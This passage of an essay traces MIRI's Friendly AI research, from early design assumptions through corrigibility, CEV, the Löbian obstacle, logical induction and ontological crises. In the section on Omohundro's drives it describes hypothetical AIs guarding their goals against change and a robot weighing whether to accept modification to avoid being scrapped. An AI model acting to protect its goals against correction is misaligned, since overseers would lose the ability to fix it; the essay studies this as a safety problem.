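Yudkowsky also thought that the order of work mattered. In his view, a team that starts with an architecture for Friendliness will find many places in it where any method works, while a team that starts with a large working system might be able to reuse pieces of it in a Friendly AI but probably can't add Friendliness on top. Steinhardt saw more of a sliding scale, where the more technical safety work people do, the later they can add the results to a system. Building in safety from the start would take the least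 technical work, but MIRI would have to persuade far more people to do it. The industry did not wait for MIRI's architecture, so the only option left on Steinhardt's scale for existing systems is to add safety late.

Steinhardt suspected that MIRI wanted formal proof where statistical tests would be enough. Yudkowsky trusted statistics within limits. If 1,000 independent draws from the same barrel produce no failures, the next draw has less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing (1 in 1,002 by Laplace's rule of succession, a standard estimate). But 10,000 successes in simulation do not support the same inference about the real world, because it is a different barrel. An AI that becomes superintelligent will meet conditions that no test included, and each change it makes to its own code is another chance of a critical failure. Yudkowsky did not believe that testing alone could make anyone even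 90% confident.

Muehlhauser instead described a mixture of methods, as in the software for a Mars rover. Engineers would test some parts, prove certain properties of the system and add spare hardware in case of damage, making proof one safeguard among several. Yudkowsky's argument against relying on tests applies however people build the AI, and at least as well to a trained network, whose makers have little except tests to rely on.

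### From a design to a list of problems

In April 2014 MIRI (2014) still described the core challenge as "the design of stably self-improving AIs with desirable goals". It thought that perhaps fewer than five people in the world worked on Friendly AI full time. That December it published a technical agenda, Soares and Fallenstein's *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. The jobs that Yudkowsky had given to the parts of his AI reappeared there as research problems:

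- **World model.** How can an AI reason about a world that contains the AI itself? How can it assign probabilities to mathematical statements that it has no time to check?
- **Goal system.** How can an AI trust a successor more intelligent than itself, when it can't predict the successor's actions one by one? The agenda calls this Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. (A result in mathematical logic, the Löbian obstacle, makes it hard for an AI to trust a successor that reasons as it does.)
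- **Correction.** How can an AI tolerate its designers' errors? *Corrigibility*, with its unsolved shutdown problem, was among the papers MIRI listed alongside the agenda.
- **Extrapolation procedure.** How can an AI learn what people value?

These questions are difficulties that MIRI expected any sufficiently capable design to raise, and a programmer could not have built an AI from them. In a later version, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein included a section called "Toward a Formal Understanding of the Problem".

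MIRI added an agenda for machine learning in 2016. Taylor and colleagues (2016) chose eight research areas and sorted them by two approaches. Researchers could try to give an AI the right objective, or limit the damage from a slightly wrong one, for example by designing the AI to avoid large side effects. The approaches overlap, because avoiding a catastrophe caused by a programmer's mistake is also something people value.

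A talk on this agenda, MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, listed six problems that might arise if advanced AI resembled the trained systems of the time. They included actions that people find hard to evaluate, test examples that the training data leave ambiguous, and strange cases that technically satisfy a goal. Yudkowsky had made the point about ambiguous examples ten years earlier, when he used the tiny smiley faces in his argument with Hibbard. MIRI now had researchers asking what to do about a network that had learned the wrong concept, whereas the early plan had been to avoid building one.

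The institute was still pursuing a different kind of AI in 2017, when it began a third line of work, mostly unpublished, described as "seeking entirely new low-level foundations for optimization". It also wanted to find parts of thinking that people could make transparent. Soares, by then executive director, wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the research he was most excited about aimed to provide foundations for an AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent. He said the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort.

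Soares did not know whether to blame the group's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory behind the project. Money was probably not the main problem, since MIRI spent about $7.4 million in 2020, roughly 15 times its annual spending in early 2011. He said the project stopped partly because progress was slow, and he thought the work had a deadline. The failure is therefore good evidence that this group could not find an alternative to gradient descent quickly, but much weaker evidence that none exists.

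MIRI's theorists had meanwhile begun to question the idealized agent behind the early designs. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames treat the boundary between an agent and its environment as depending on how someone divides up the situation, rather than as fixed. Abram Demski cited his own essay "An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions" as a small technical point that indicated a larger change of perspective in the field. Even at MIRI, the formula with P in one part of the AI and U in another was no longer an obvious starting point.

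### CEV becomes a target for a later AI

By the mid-2010s Yudkowsky had also changed his mind about what a first AI should do. Arbital presents CEV as a target that everyone in a project might accept for their second AI. The first should be a Task AGI, which carries out a limited job that people give it. That job would be a "pivotal act", which would remove the immediate danger of someone else building a catastrophic AI.

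Arbital gives several reasons for the change. An AI running CEV has an open-ended mission and works on its own, which makes it harder to build safely than an AI with a limited job. CEV is also an odd, recursive goal. Because its terms are hard to define, programmers might first have to build an AI that does what they know they mean, then tell it to carry out CEV. They probably could not write even that AI's goal directly, so they would need a system that could learn it. CEV would then depend on solving two other unsolved problems, and all three solutions would have to work in the first AI more intelligent than people.

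Yudkowsky thought this unlikely, particularly if general AI was 20 years away or less. He thought CEV would be a good first target only if it turned out to be formally simpler than it looks and people had unusually long to prepare. In the meantime it was politically useful, because rival groups could agree to do it once the immediate danger was over. In 2023 he wrote that CEV probably "wasn't a good move for baseline humans" to try at all, even with a long time to deliberate. He now objected that the people who would implement it were not intelligent enough.

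Because a Task AGI's makers do not give it everything they value, it has to accept correction, and nobody has shown how to build an AI that reliably does. In his 2022 essay "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky distinguished two kinds of AI. The first wants exactly what people would want, so they can leave it to run the future. The second wants something else but lets people correct it. He considered both unsolved, for different reasons, and warned that people who switch between the two can fail to see the difficulties of each. He also thought that correctability tends to conflict with any reasoning that selects actions for their results.

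A suitable task is also hard to find. A common example is an AI that burns all the world's GPUs, the chips on which companies train neural networks. Wei Dai (2025), in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, objected that everyone would start building new GPUs the next day. Burning GPUs was only an example, and Yudkowsky had another task in mind, but Dai thought that task had similar problems. The makers of a limited AI don't have to define everything people value, but they still have to find one action small enough to specify that would also end the race.

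### From building an AI to stopping one

In 2022, Yudkowsky was pessimistic about alignment because he thought researchers had too little time. He says in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* that he is not claiming any of the difficulties would be impossible for human scientists with 100 years and unlimited retries. His example is the function that each unit of a neural network applies to its input. Most researchers used an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid for decades before the field discovered and popularized the ReLU, a simpler function that returns zero for a negative input and leaves a positive one unchanged. He thinks alignment may have equally simple answers, but that people will have to use the equivalent of sigmoids on the "first critical try", when failure would kill them.

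The release of OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made some people at MIRI even more pessimistic. According to MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), the models suggested that building a catastrophic AI might take few or no further advances in algorithms. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate of the time until general AI was nine years and the mean was 14.6. Politicians and the public had also taken the risk more seriously than MIRI expected. MIRI therefore decided in 2023 to work mainly for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that public communication and policy change were MIRI's new top priority.

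Soares and Yudkowsky no longer think that people should attempt alignment at their present level of ability. They would have humanity enhance its own intelligence first, perhaps by running human minds on computers, and leave alignment to the enhanced people. In 2001, the plan was for ordinary programmers to guide an AI as it improved itself.

Lisa Thiergart, also at MIRI, disagreed. She thought that research was the institute's greater advantage in the long run, and that technical evidence aimed at regulators and AI companies would achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. A commenter on the update estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar basic concepts. Physicists once spent decades looking for the ether because they all assumed a state of absolute rest, and progress came quickly when Einstein dropped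 the assumption. The comparison has some merit, since Soares himself allowed that the theory behind his project might be flawed, but it gives no reason to expect the new concepts in time.

By 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares were arguing that the intentions of an AI's makers hardly matter. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes modern AI as grown rather than crafted. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, a page on the book's companion website, adds that nobody has a safety manual based on a comprehensive understanding of an AI's internals, and that an AI's preferences "aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest." Yudkowsky had devised CEV partly to stop programmers from writing their own values into an AI, but he now thinks they would not know how to do so even if they wanted to.

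### What became of each assumption

| Assumption | Early statement | What became of it | When, and on whose word |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who understand the AI's code write it | *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) | MIRI stopped expecting it of the fastest projects, but pursued it in its own research until 2020 | Muehlhauser in 2013 (MIRI); Soares in 2020 (MIRI) |
| People can read and write the goal system | *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) | Became theory about how an AI could learn values; Yudkowsky and Soares deny that it describes today's AI | Soares and Fallenstein in 2014; If Anyone Builds It in 2025 |
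| Programmers know the AI's concepts | Implied in *Creating Friendly AI*, where programmers teach the AI about Friendliness in words | Yudkowsky relaxed it for perception; MIRI then studied what to do when a trained AI's concepts differ from ours | Yudkowsky in 2013 (MIRI); Taylor and colleagues in 2016 |
| The makers can prove that the goal survives self-modification | *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), as the abstract invariant | Became theory, under the name of Vingean reflection | Soares and Fallenstein in 2014 |
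| The first AI should carry out CEV | *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) | Yudkowsky dropped it in favour of a limited AI, and later doubted that unenhanced people should try CEV at all | Arbital, mid-2010s and 2023 |
| A small team builds the AI itself | The institute's mission from 2000 | MIRI made it conditional, then replaced it with a campaign for a halt | Muehlhauser in 2013 (MIRI); MIRI in 2024 |
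| The AI improves itself by understanding its own code | *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) | Yudkowsky kept it as a danger | Yudkowsky in 2013 (MIRI) |

A self-improving AI made by training would understand itself less well than Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to. It might read and improve the code that trains its successor, but that code does not list the successor's goals or the facts it will know, so an AI that understood every line could still be wrong about what it was producing.

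Yudkowsky had hoped that a seed AI would check each change to itself against its goal before making it. To do the same, a trained model would have to test its successor or examine the successor's parameters, as human engineers do. Training and testing a successor also takes time, which may give people chances to intervene that they would not have with a seed AI that improved itself in hours. Those chances are useful only if people can recognize a bad change from its results.

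### Was it ever a blueprint?

Some defenders of MIRI's work argue that its purpose was to clarify concepts, so the success of a different kind of AI does not refute it. In the discussion of Dai's essay, one commenter said that when he entered the field, he saw an AI with power over the whole world mainly as a test case for thought experiments. He argued that a design that would be terrible with unlimited power is probably also bad for a difficult limited task, because both cases depend on many of the same things. But he accepted that there had been a real plan to build such an AI in 2004, give or take three years.

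The defence that these proposals were thought experiments fits the 2014 agenda, which sets out problems but no design for a machine. It also has some support in the earlier texts. Yudkowsky warned in 2001 that his diagrams did not show data structures, and in 2008 he described himself as working from an incomplete map of Friendly AI towards a complete one. But he wanted the complete map so that he could build from it. In its tax filings, the institute gave its purpose as creating a Friendly AI, and the 2001 book has separate sections on injunctions, programmers' affirmations and layered detection of mistakes, which are all mechanisms for a working goal system. In 2004 he allowed programmers several years to work on the initial dynamic. As late as 2013 he was telling Karnofsky that the mission was to go and build a Friendly AI. The early texts are preliminary designs by people who meant to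 finish them, so the defence suits only the later work.

Dai had argued against the plan since 2004, and he thinks it was a bad one even if alignment had turned out to be easy. A small team working quickly and in secret could miss a hidden problem, and outsiders would have no chance to find it. He compared this with cryptography, where experts have checked published proofs that a system is secure, and years later someone has broken the system because the proof made a false assumption about what an attacker could do. The commenter replied that experts can build systems that are probably secure, provided they state which attacks and mathematical conjectures their guarantees depend on. Dai said he would worry less if thousands of first-rate researchers had spent years checking the AI, but MIRI's need for speed and secrecy ruled that out. He had once asked Yudkowsky how anyone would catch his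 mistakes if he was the only philosopher on the team.

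## Whether a goal survives changes to the AI's code and concepts

Dai's warning about proofs that rest on a false assumption applies most directly to the goal system, because the institute most wanted proof there. A seed AI would rewrite its code and replace the concepts its programmers had used to express its goal, and either change could alter the goal. Even if the AI copied its goal perfectly into each new version of its code, it could later discover that the goal's terms no longer referred to anything.

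### Why an AI would protect its goal

Fred's assistant refused to let the cousin rewrite its goal. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued more generally that almost every sufficiently powerful AI would come to protect its goal, whether its makers had used neural networks, theorem provers or anything else.

Omohundro began with inconsistent preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and never end up better off by his own standard. Competitors exploit only the weaknesses of this kind that they have found in people and animals, but an AI that can read its own code can look for all of its own. Omohundro expected such an AI to turn itself into something close to an expected utility maximizer, with its utility function written out explicitly. It would then guard that function, because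 an AI that loves books and acquires the goal of burning them will work against its original goal for the rest of its existence.

The weak step in preserving a goal is writing it out explicitly. Omohundro allowed that the first systems might have goals buried in a complicated algorithm, and he thought they would want to make those goals clear so that later versions would serve them. But several utility functions may fit everything the AI has done so far. Choosing one determines what the AI will do in new cases, which may differ from what the old algorithm would have done.

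Omohundro listed three exceptions to his rule. A utility function might refer to itself, for instance by rewarding the AI for the time its stored utility function is zero. An AI short of memory might delete parts of its goal that it never expects to use. The third exception, which he credited to Carl Shulman, is that an AI might add a desire for revenge to its goal and show the change to its enemies, so that they believe it would retaliate even if doing so left it worse off.

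*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds cases in which an AI accepts a change to its goal because it expects something worse if it refuses. A chess robot would normally resist learning to value checkers, since it would then play less chess. But if its owners will scrap it unless it agrees to divide its time between the two games, it expects to play no more chess if it refuses and 500 games if it accepts, so it accepts. Whether the robot keeps its original goal therefore depends on its forecasts, which can change with its circumstances.

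Even without such exceptions, an AI could have the motive Omohundro describes for keeping its goal and still lack the ability to keep it. In his 2008 chapter on global risk, Yudkowsky wrote that he would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy committing murder. But an AI that makes a mistake while rewriting itself could change its goal without knowing it.

### Proof as in chip design

The risk of such mistakes adds up. If each change has a one-in-a-million chance of spoiling the goal, the goal has about a 37% chance of surviving a million changes and almost no chance of surviving ten million. The makers cannot count on later versions to repair the damage, because a version with a spoiled goal has the same reason to protect that goal as its predecessor had to protect the original.

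Yudkowsky's remedy was mathematical proof. His 2008 chapter described how engineers verify a chip with 155 million transistors, which they can't patch once it is sold. A person guides the search for a proof and a machine checks every step, so a proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. People could not check such a long proof by eye, and the theorem-proving programs of the time were not intelligent enough to find one unaided. Yudkowsky hoped that an AI would be able to both find and check such proofs, and would use them to verify its own code.

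The proof would cover what the AI tries to do, not whether it succeeds. Nobody can tell from the code of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, that it will beat Garry Kasparov, but a reader might be able to prove that it searches for winning positions rather than losing ones. A claim about the search is much easier to prove than a claim about the world, because code runs on hardware that behaves almost perfectly predictably.

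A proof of this kind cannot make up for a bad choice of goal. Yudkowsky's chapter distinguished philosophical failure, in which the makers choose the wrong goal, from technical failure, in which the AI does not work as they think it does. His example of philosophical failure was a team that programs an AI to bring about the team's favourite political system, convinced that it will make everyone happy. For technical failure, he cited Hibbard's 2001 plan to train an AI on human happiness.

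In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) objected that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning with one particular algorithm, the feed-forward neural network. Reinforcement learning, he wrote, is only a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them, and Yudkowsky's own discussions of goals make the same separation. Hibbard was right about the framework, but proving that a motive survives requires an exact statement of the motive, and nobody has such a statement for a motive that a neural network has learned from examples.

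In 2004 Yudkowsky thought that keeping a well-specified goal fixed was relatively straightforward in theory. His list of the easier ways to wipe out humanity included a team that achieves near-certain self-improvement with a fixed goal but does not understand what that goal will lead the AI to do. He discovered how hard keeping a goal fixed through self-improvement was when he tried to write down the mathematics.

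### The Löbian obstacle

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals. Those agents approve others in turn, in a repeating pattern like tiles on a floor. The most straightforward way to formalize this fails because of a theorem in mathematical logic.

A hypothetical agent reasons in a formal system T, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic plus some facts about the world. Its goal is G, and it takes an action only if T proves that the action leads to G. It is considering whether to build a more intelligent successor that follows the same rule and uses the same T. The notation □φ means "T proves φ".

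1. The agent cannot check the successor's actions one by one. If it could predict all of them, the successor would not be more intelligent in any useful way.
2. It can prove something general. Whenever the successor takes an action *b*, the successor has found a proof in T that *b* leads to G. So the agent knows □(*b* leads to G).
3. To approve the successor, it must conclude that *b* really does lead to G. For that it needs the principle □φ → φ, meaning that if T proves a statement, the statement is true.
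4. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, says that if T proves □φ → φ for some statement φ, then T proves φ.
5. If T proved the principle for every statement, it would therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1. A consistent T cannot do this, so the agent cannot approve the successor in this way.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then φ", written □ψ → φ. Kurt Gödel's methods guarantee that such a sentence exists. If T proves ψ, then T also proves that it proves ψ, so it proves φ. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □ψ → □φ. If T also proves □φ → φ, as the theorem assumes, then it proves □ψ → φ, which is equivalent to ψ. T therefore proves ψ, and so it proves φ, which is the theorem's conclusion.

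The result is awkward because the agent relies on any proof in T that it finds, yet it cannot endorse another agent for relying on proofs it has not seen. The research started with the suggestion that an AI should rewrite itself only if each rewrite comes with a proof of safety. But if the rewritten AI will keep making decisions by the same rule, its safety cannot be proved in T.

The agent can avoid the obstacle by building a successor that uses a weaker system. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true. An agent that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T₀. An agent that starts with T₁₀₀ can approve a chain of a hundred successors, each with a weaker system than the last. The chain then has to stop, which is a strange limit for an AI that is supposed to become more capable with every generation.

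Logicians can also construct infinite chains of systems, each weaker than the one before, but unlimited trust in one's successors creates its own problem. Suppose an agent's goal is for somebody to press a button at some time. Today's agent reasons that tomorrow's agent will make sure of it, so it doesn't need to press the button now. Tomorrow's agent reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses it. Yudkowsky called this the procrastination paradox.

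Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the Löbian obstacle, but thought these only partly solved the underlying puzzle. They also assumed an agent that acts on certainties, which left open how an agent that has only probabilities should approve its successors.

### Trust without certainty

Armstrong noticed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent that is 99.9% confident in its successor's conclusions does not claim the complete certainty that causes the problem. But it needs sensible probabilities for mathematical statements it has not proved, including statements about its own reasoning. The ordinary rules of probability don't help, because they assume the reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs.

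Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, gave an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and improves these probabilities over time. They treat each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. The prices are good enough if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. (The traders may use any strategy that a computer can run in polynomial time, roughly meaning that the work does not explode as the problem grows.)

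Suppose the algorithm has to price the claim that a very distant digit of π is a 7 before it can calculate that digit. If it kept pricing such claims at 30 cents, a trader could make unlimited profit by selling a share in each, because only about one in ten would pay out. The price therefore has to settle near 10 cents. The same criterion lets the algorithm hold accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs without the usual paradoxes of self-reference.

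The algorithm, called a logical inductor, also trusts its later self. If it supposes that its later self will give a statement a probability above *p*, its own probability for the statement, on that supposition, is at least about *p*. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that this rules out a kind of self-distrust that is possible even when one's present and future probabilities are expected to agree on average. Suppose a reasoner gives a statement a probability of 50% today and expects to give it either 90% or 10% next month, with equal chances. The average is right, but the reasoner might also believe that the statement is true exactly when next month's figure is 10%, and so think its future self will be wrong either way.

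The proof-based agent could not have this kind of trust, which covers only beliefs. An AI also has to trust what its later self will do. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) says that an agent trusts its later self if it would not choose to modify that self, given the chance.

An agent can fail this test even if its goal never changes. Imagine a perfect predictor that tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if it foresees that the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay after heads can expect to gain 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $10, so an agent that reasons from its current information will refuse. Before the toss, such an agent therefore has a reason to rewrite its code so that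 it will pay, even though its goal is still to get money.

Updateless decision theory, which Dai introduced in 2009, removes this reason. An updateless agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in, so it pays without having to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues prove that an updateless agent that chooses its entire policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, if its success depends only on what it does and not on how it thinks.

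They found this unsatisfying because a single calculation fixes every later action, so the agent never has to trust a later self. Their stronger theorem covers an agent that decides each case as it arises. This agent knows that its later self will choose by the same rule, but not what it will choose. The theorem requires five assumptions, at least two of them severe. Each self-modification may change only one decision and may not force further modifications. The agent must also know how good its later choice will be without knowing what it is, which they compare to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found it.

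They present these results as mathematical sketches and hope to combine them with logical induction, but several problems make this difficult. An updateless agent acts on its first beliefs, and a logical inductor's first beliefs can be almost anything. A learning agent also cannot find out by experience whether a permanent change to itself was good, because it will never have seen all the consequences.

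So the theory is much less complete than Yudkowsky expected in 2004, but that does not imply that goals drift. Löb's theorem limits what an agent can prove about its successor, and a successor can be reliable without anyone having proved it. An AI whose utility function is stored in a single file can copy that file repeatedly without error. The risk is in the code that uses the file, such as the code that searches for plans or decides which predicted futures count as good.

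A theorem could settle whether a goal survives changes to the AI's code if it covered an agent with limited computing power, a successor whose choices the agent cannot predict or value in advance, and changes to more than one decision at a time. Goertzel would have preferred an experiment. Researchers could let a system rewrite itself thousands of times, with each version checking the next against its goal, and test the goal on cases hidden from the system. If the goal drifted even though every version passed its check, Yudkowsky's mechanism would have failed. If the goal stayed the same, the experiment would show that the mechanism can work without a proof, at least for similar changes.

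### Diamond after a change of physics

Suppose an AI's goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Its world model contains atoms as basic objects, and its programmers define diamond as carbon atoms that are each bonded to four other carbon atoms. The AI then learns that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons, and later that quantum fields describe these particles better. Its new model predicts more accurately but no longer has anything labelled "carbon atom". The AI's utility function searches each predicted future for carbon atoms, finds none and returns zero.

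The AI might not stop working when this happens. Suppose it is 99.9999% sure of the new physics and gives the old physics the remaining 0.0001%. Every action scores zero in the new model, so its decisions depend entirely on the old one. It would act as if atoms were basic objects, although it is almost certain that they are not.

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gave this problem its name. Peter de Blanc, who wrote the paper at the Singularity Institute, used "ontology" for the model in which an agent predicts and evaluates the results of its actions. An agent that replaces its ontology faces a crisis if its goal is not well defined in the new one. It cannot make plans until it has resolved the crisis.

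An agent could avoid the crisis by having goals only about its own sensory inputs, because the set of possible inputs stays the same whatever the agent believes about physics. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a universal agent, does this by maximizing the values it receives on its reward channel. De Blanc rejected the idea because people want changes in the world, and an agent whose goal is to maximize a signal may manipulate it.

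He proposed translating the goal. Suppose a utility function U assigns a value to each state in the old model, O₀. The agent looks for a map φ from each state in the new model, O₁, to a state in the old one, or to a probability distribution over old states. It then values a new state by applying U to its translation, U(φ(state)).

Many such maps exist, so de Blanc needed a way to choose a good one. He wanted each model to be able to stand in for the other. The agent should be able to take a state in the new model, translate it into the old one, predict the effect of an action there, translate the result back, and get nearly the same answer as the new model gives directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also agree about what the agent will see. His method chooses φ, and a second map φ⁻¹ that goes from old states to new ones, to make this sum as small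 as possible:

In the expression Σ D(T₁ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀φ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ D(T₀ ‖ φT₁φ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹), the sums are over the agent's possible actions.

The tables T₀ and T₁ list how likely an action is to lead from one state to another in each model. The tables A₀ and A₁ list what the agent is likely to sense in each state. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. It is zero if the two distributions match.

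De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. The agent can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five places. Starting from random guesses and improving them step by step, his program found several different solutions. The best of ten runs gave this translation:

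| Place in the new corridor | Place in the old corridor |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The right end of the new corridor gets a utility of 1 and every other place gets 0, as most people would expect.

The goal was easy to translate because the agent can see when it has reached an end. Suppose it had instead wanted to stand in the second place from the left. The same table would give the new second place a utility of 1 and the middle place about 0.5. The 0.5 depends only on how the two models match up, not on why anyone wanted the agent in the second place. If the purpose was to keep it one step from the left wall, the middle place should have a utility of 0.

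De Blanc called his method ad hoc and acknowledged that it works only for models with a finite number of states, takes too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the agent's sensors and controls stay the same. He hoped others would find better solutions and suggested studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes.

### Goals that refer to a model the AI has yet to learn

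Daniel Dewey's 2011 paper *Learning What to Value* has the agent learn its utility function as it goes along. The agent chooses the action that maximizes

Σ P(*h* | *a*) × Σ P(U | *h*) × U(*h*).

The first sum covers every possible history *h* of the agent's actions and observations, past and future, and the second covers every candidate utility function U. The formula resembles the one for the 2001 design, but Dewey states explicitly that the probabilities depend on the evidence in the history. His agent also judges each future using the evidence it would provide about the right goal.

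The formula does not mention atoms or quantum fields, so it still applies if the agent's theory of physics changes. But the designers still have to supply the candidates and the rule of evidence, as they did in 2001. If every candidate about diamond uses the old definition of carbon, the agent will become confident in a goal that it cannot interpret using its new model.

In a 2012 paper, *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard put the model first. His agent starts by finding the model *q* that best balances simplicity against its history of observations *h*, which means maximizing P(*h* | *q*) × 2^(−length of *q*). It then calculates utility from the states *z* of the world according to that model:

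U(*h*) = Σ P(*z* | *h*, *q*) × *u*(*z*).

The agent's utility depends on what its model represents, not on its sensory inputs, so the agent gains nothing by fooling its own sensors. Hibbard also showed that, under the usual assumptions, such an agent would not choose to modify its utility function.

The programmers have to write *u* before they know what variables the model will contain. Hibbard proposed writing a specification that the agent matches to structures in its learned model. For the diamond-making AI, the specification might describe how diamond looks, scratches and burns instead of listing atoms. He accepted that such a specification assumes something about the environment and so could not work in every possible world, but he thought it should work for agents that people design to act in this one. The outcome depends on what counts as a match, both when De Blanc's agent matches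 an old model to a new one and when Hibbard's agent matches a description to a model.

### The pointers problem

Hibbard's approach suits diamond, which has physical properties that a programmer can list. People's values are harder to match to a model. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that people value things in their world models, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, and that these are latent variables, which people infer and never observe directly. The light that reaches someone's eyes does not fully determine where the atoms in a tree are, let alone whether a smiling stranger is happy.

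John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, assumes for the sake of argument that a person is an ideal decision-maker who maximizes the expected value of *u*(X), where X stands for these latent variables. The person wants X itself to be good, not just to believe that it is. An AI meant to help therefore has to find out what X corresponds to in the real world.

Sometimes the thing a person cares about does not exist. Someone may sincerely want ghosts to be happy, but there are no ghosts whose happiness the AI could improve, and making her believe they are happy would not give her what she wants. External reference semantics assumes that the AI's goal refers to something that exists and that the AI can identify it.

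Asking people does not solve this problem. Suppose the AI shows a woman pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. She ranks a world low if she sees a mass grave in the pictures, but not if the pictures leave the grave out. The AI may conclude that she prefers massacres that go unreported. If it asks her to rank its possible actions instead, she has to predict their consequences, and some of them may not fit into her model of the world at all, just as a medieval scholar could not usefully rank plans for genetic engineering. Watching her behaviour also leaves gaps, because she may care about people whose lives she will never affect, and her choices can't reveal that.

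The AI seems to need both the woman's model and its own, because using hers would make it repeat her mistakes about the world, while its own better model may not define the things she cares about. A sequel by another author, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), adds that readers had taken several related problems to be the main one, and that all of them arise from the plan to have an AI learn people's values. An AI with a narrower job needs fewer human concepts, though the diamond example suggests that even one can cause trouble.

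There may also be no neutral way to translate a goal into new concepts. A woman who stops believing in ghosts might transfer her concern for them to the memory of the dead, to the living people who miss them, or to nothing at all. The right choice depends on her, and two people who once shared the belief could choose differently. CEV partly answers this by having the AI predict what she would want if she knew that there were no ghosts, which replaces the problem of translating concepts with one of predicting people.

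### Do different minds find the same concepts?

Wentworth saw some reason for optimism. The concept of a tree describes a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, so an observer can learn something about other trees by examining one. He expected that an alien or an AI with a very different world model would notice the pattern too, because it helps with prediction. If most of what people care about is like this, an AI that replaces its model of physics will still have trees and diamonds in its new world model.

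Wentworth and David Lorell gave this hope a mathematical form in a 2025 paper, *Natural Latents: Latent Variables Stable Across Ontologies*. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about an environment but may explain them with different latent variables. They ask when one agent's variable must be a function of the other's, so that a translation is certain to exist. A variable qualifies if it meets two conditions, at least approximately:

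- Once an agent knows the variable, the separate parts of what it observes tell it nothing more about one another.
- The agent can work out the variable even if some of the parts are missing.

The bias of a coin meets both conditions. Someone who knows that a coin lands heads 70% of the time learns nothing about later tosses from earlier ones, and any large batch of tosses is enough to reveal that rate. Any other agent whose variables account for how the tosses are related must also have the bias somewhere in its model, under whatever name. Wentworth and Lorell show that, without further assumptions, no weaker conditions would guarantee a translation.

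The theorem is useful for diamond, since almost any piece of a large crystal shows what the whole is made of. It is less clear whether the theorem covers fairness or dignity, whose examples may have much less in common. The theorem also assumes that the old and new theories make equal predictions, but an AI usually replaces its physics because the old theory made worse ones. The two theories may still agree about objects large enough for people to see. Everyday concepts would then survive, but finer ones might not.

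Experiments on neural networks give some support to the idea of shared concepts. In their 2024 paper *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues tested whether networks trained on images and networks trained on text represent the same items as similar. More capable networks agreed more, but agreement was only about 0.16 on a scale that runs to 1. The researchers did not know how much of the gap was noise and how much was real difference.

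*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reported a stronger result. An embedding is the list of numbers a network uses to represent a piece of text, and embeddings from two different networks normally cannot be compared. The researchers trained a translator between the embeddings of different networks without showing it any text that both had processed. Its translations came close to the embeddings the second network would have produced itself, which would be impossible unless the networks arranged texts in similar ways. This is much the kind of match de Blanc wanted, with no person labelling which state corresponds to which.

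Both results are about networks that learned from human writing and photographs. The networks might agree because the world contains natural concepts, or because people had already sorted the world into categories before the networks were trained. An AI that works out physics from its own experiments would get less help from those categories. A shared concept also does not give an AI a goal. Somebody still has to find the part of the model that represents diamond, connect the utility function to it, and keep the connection in place as the model changes.

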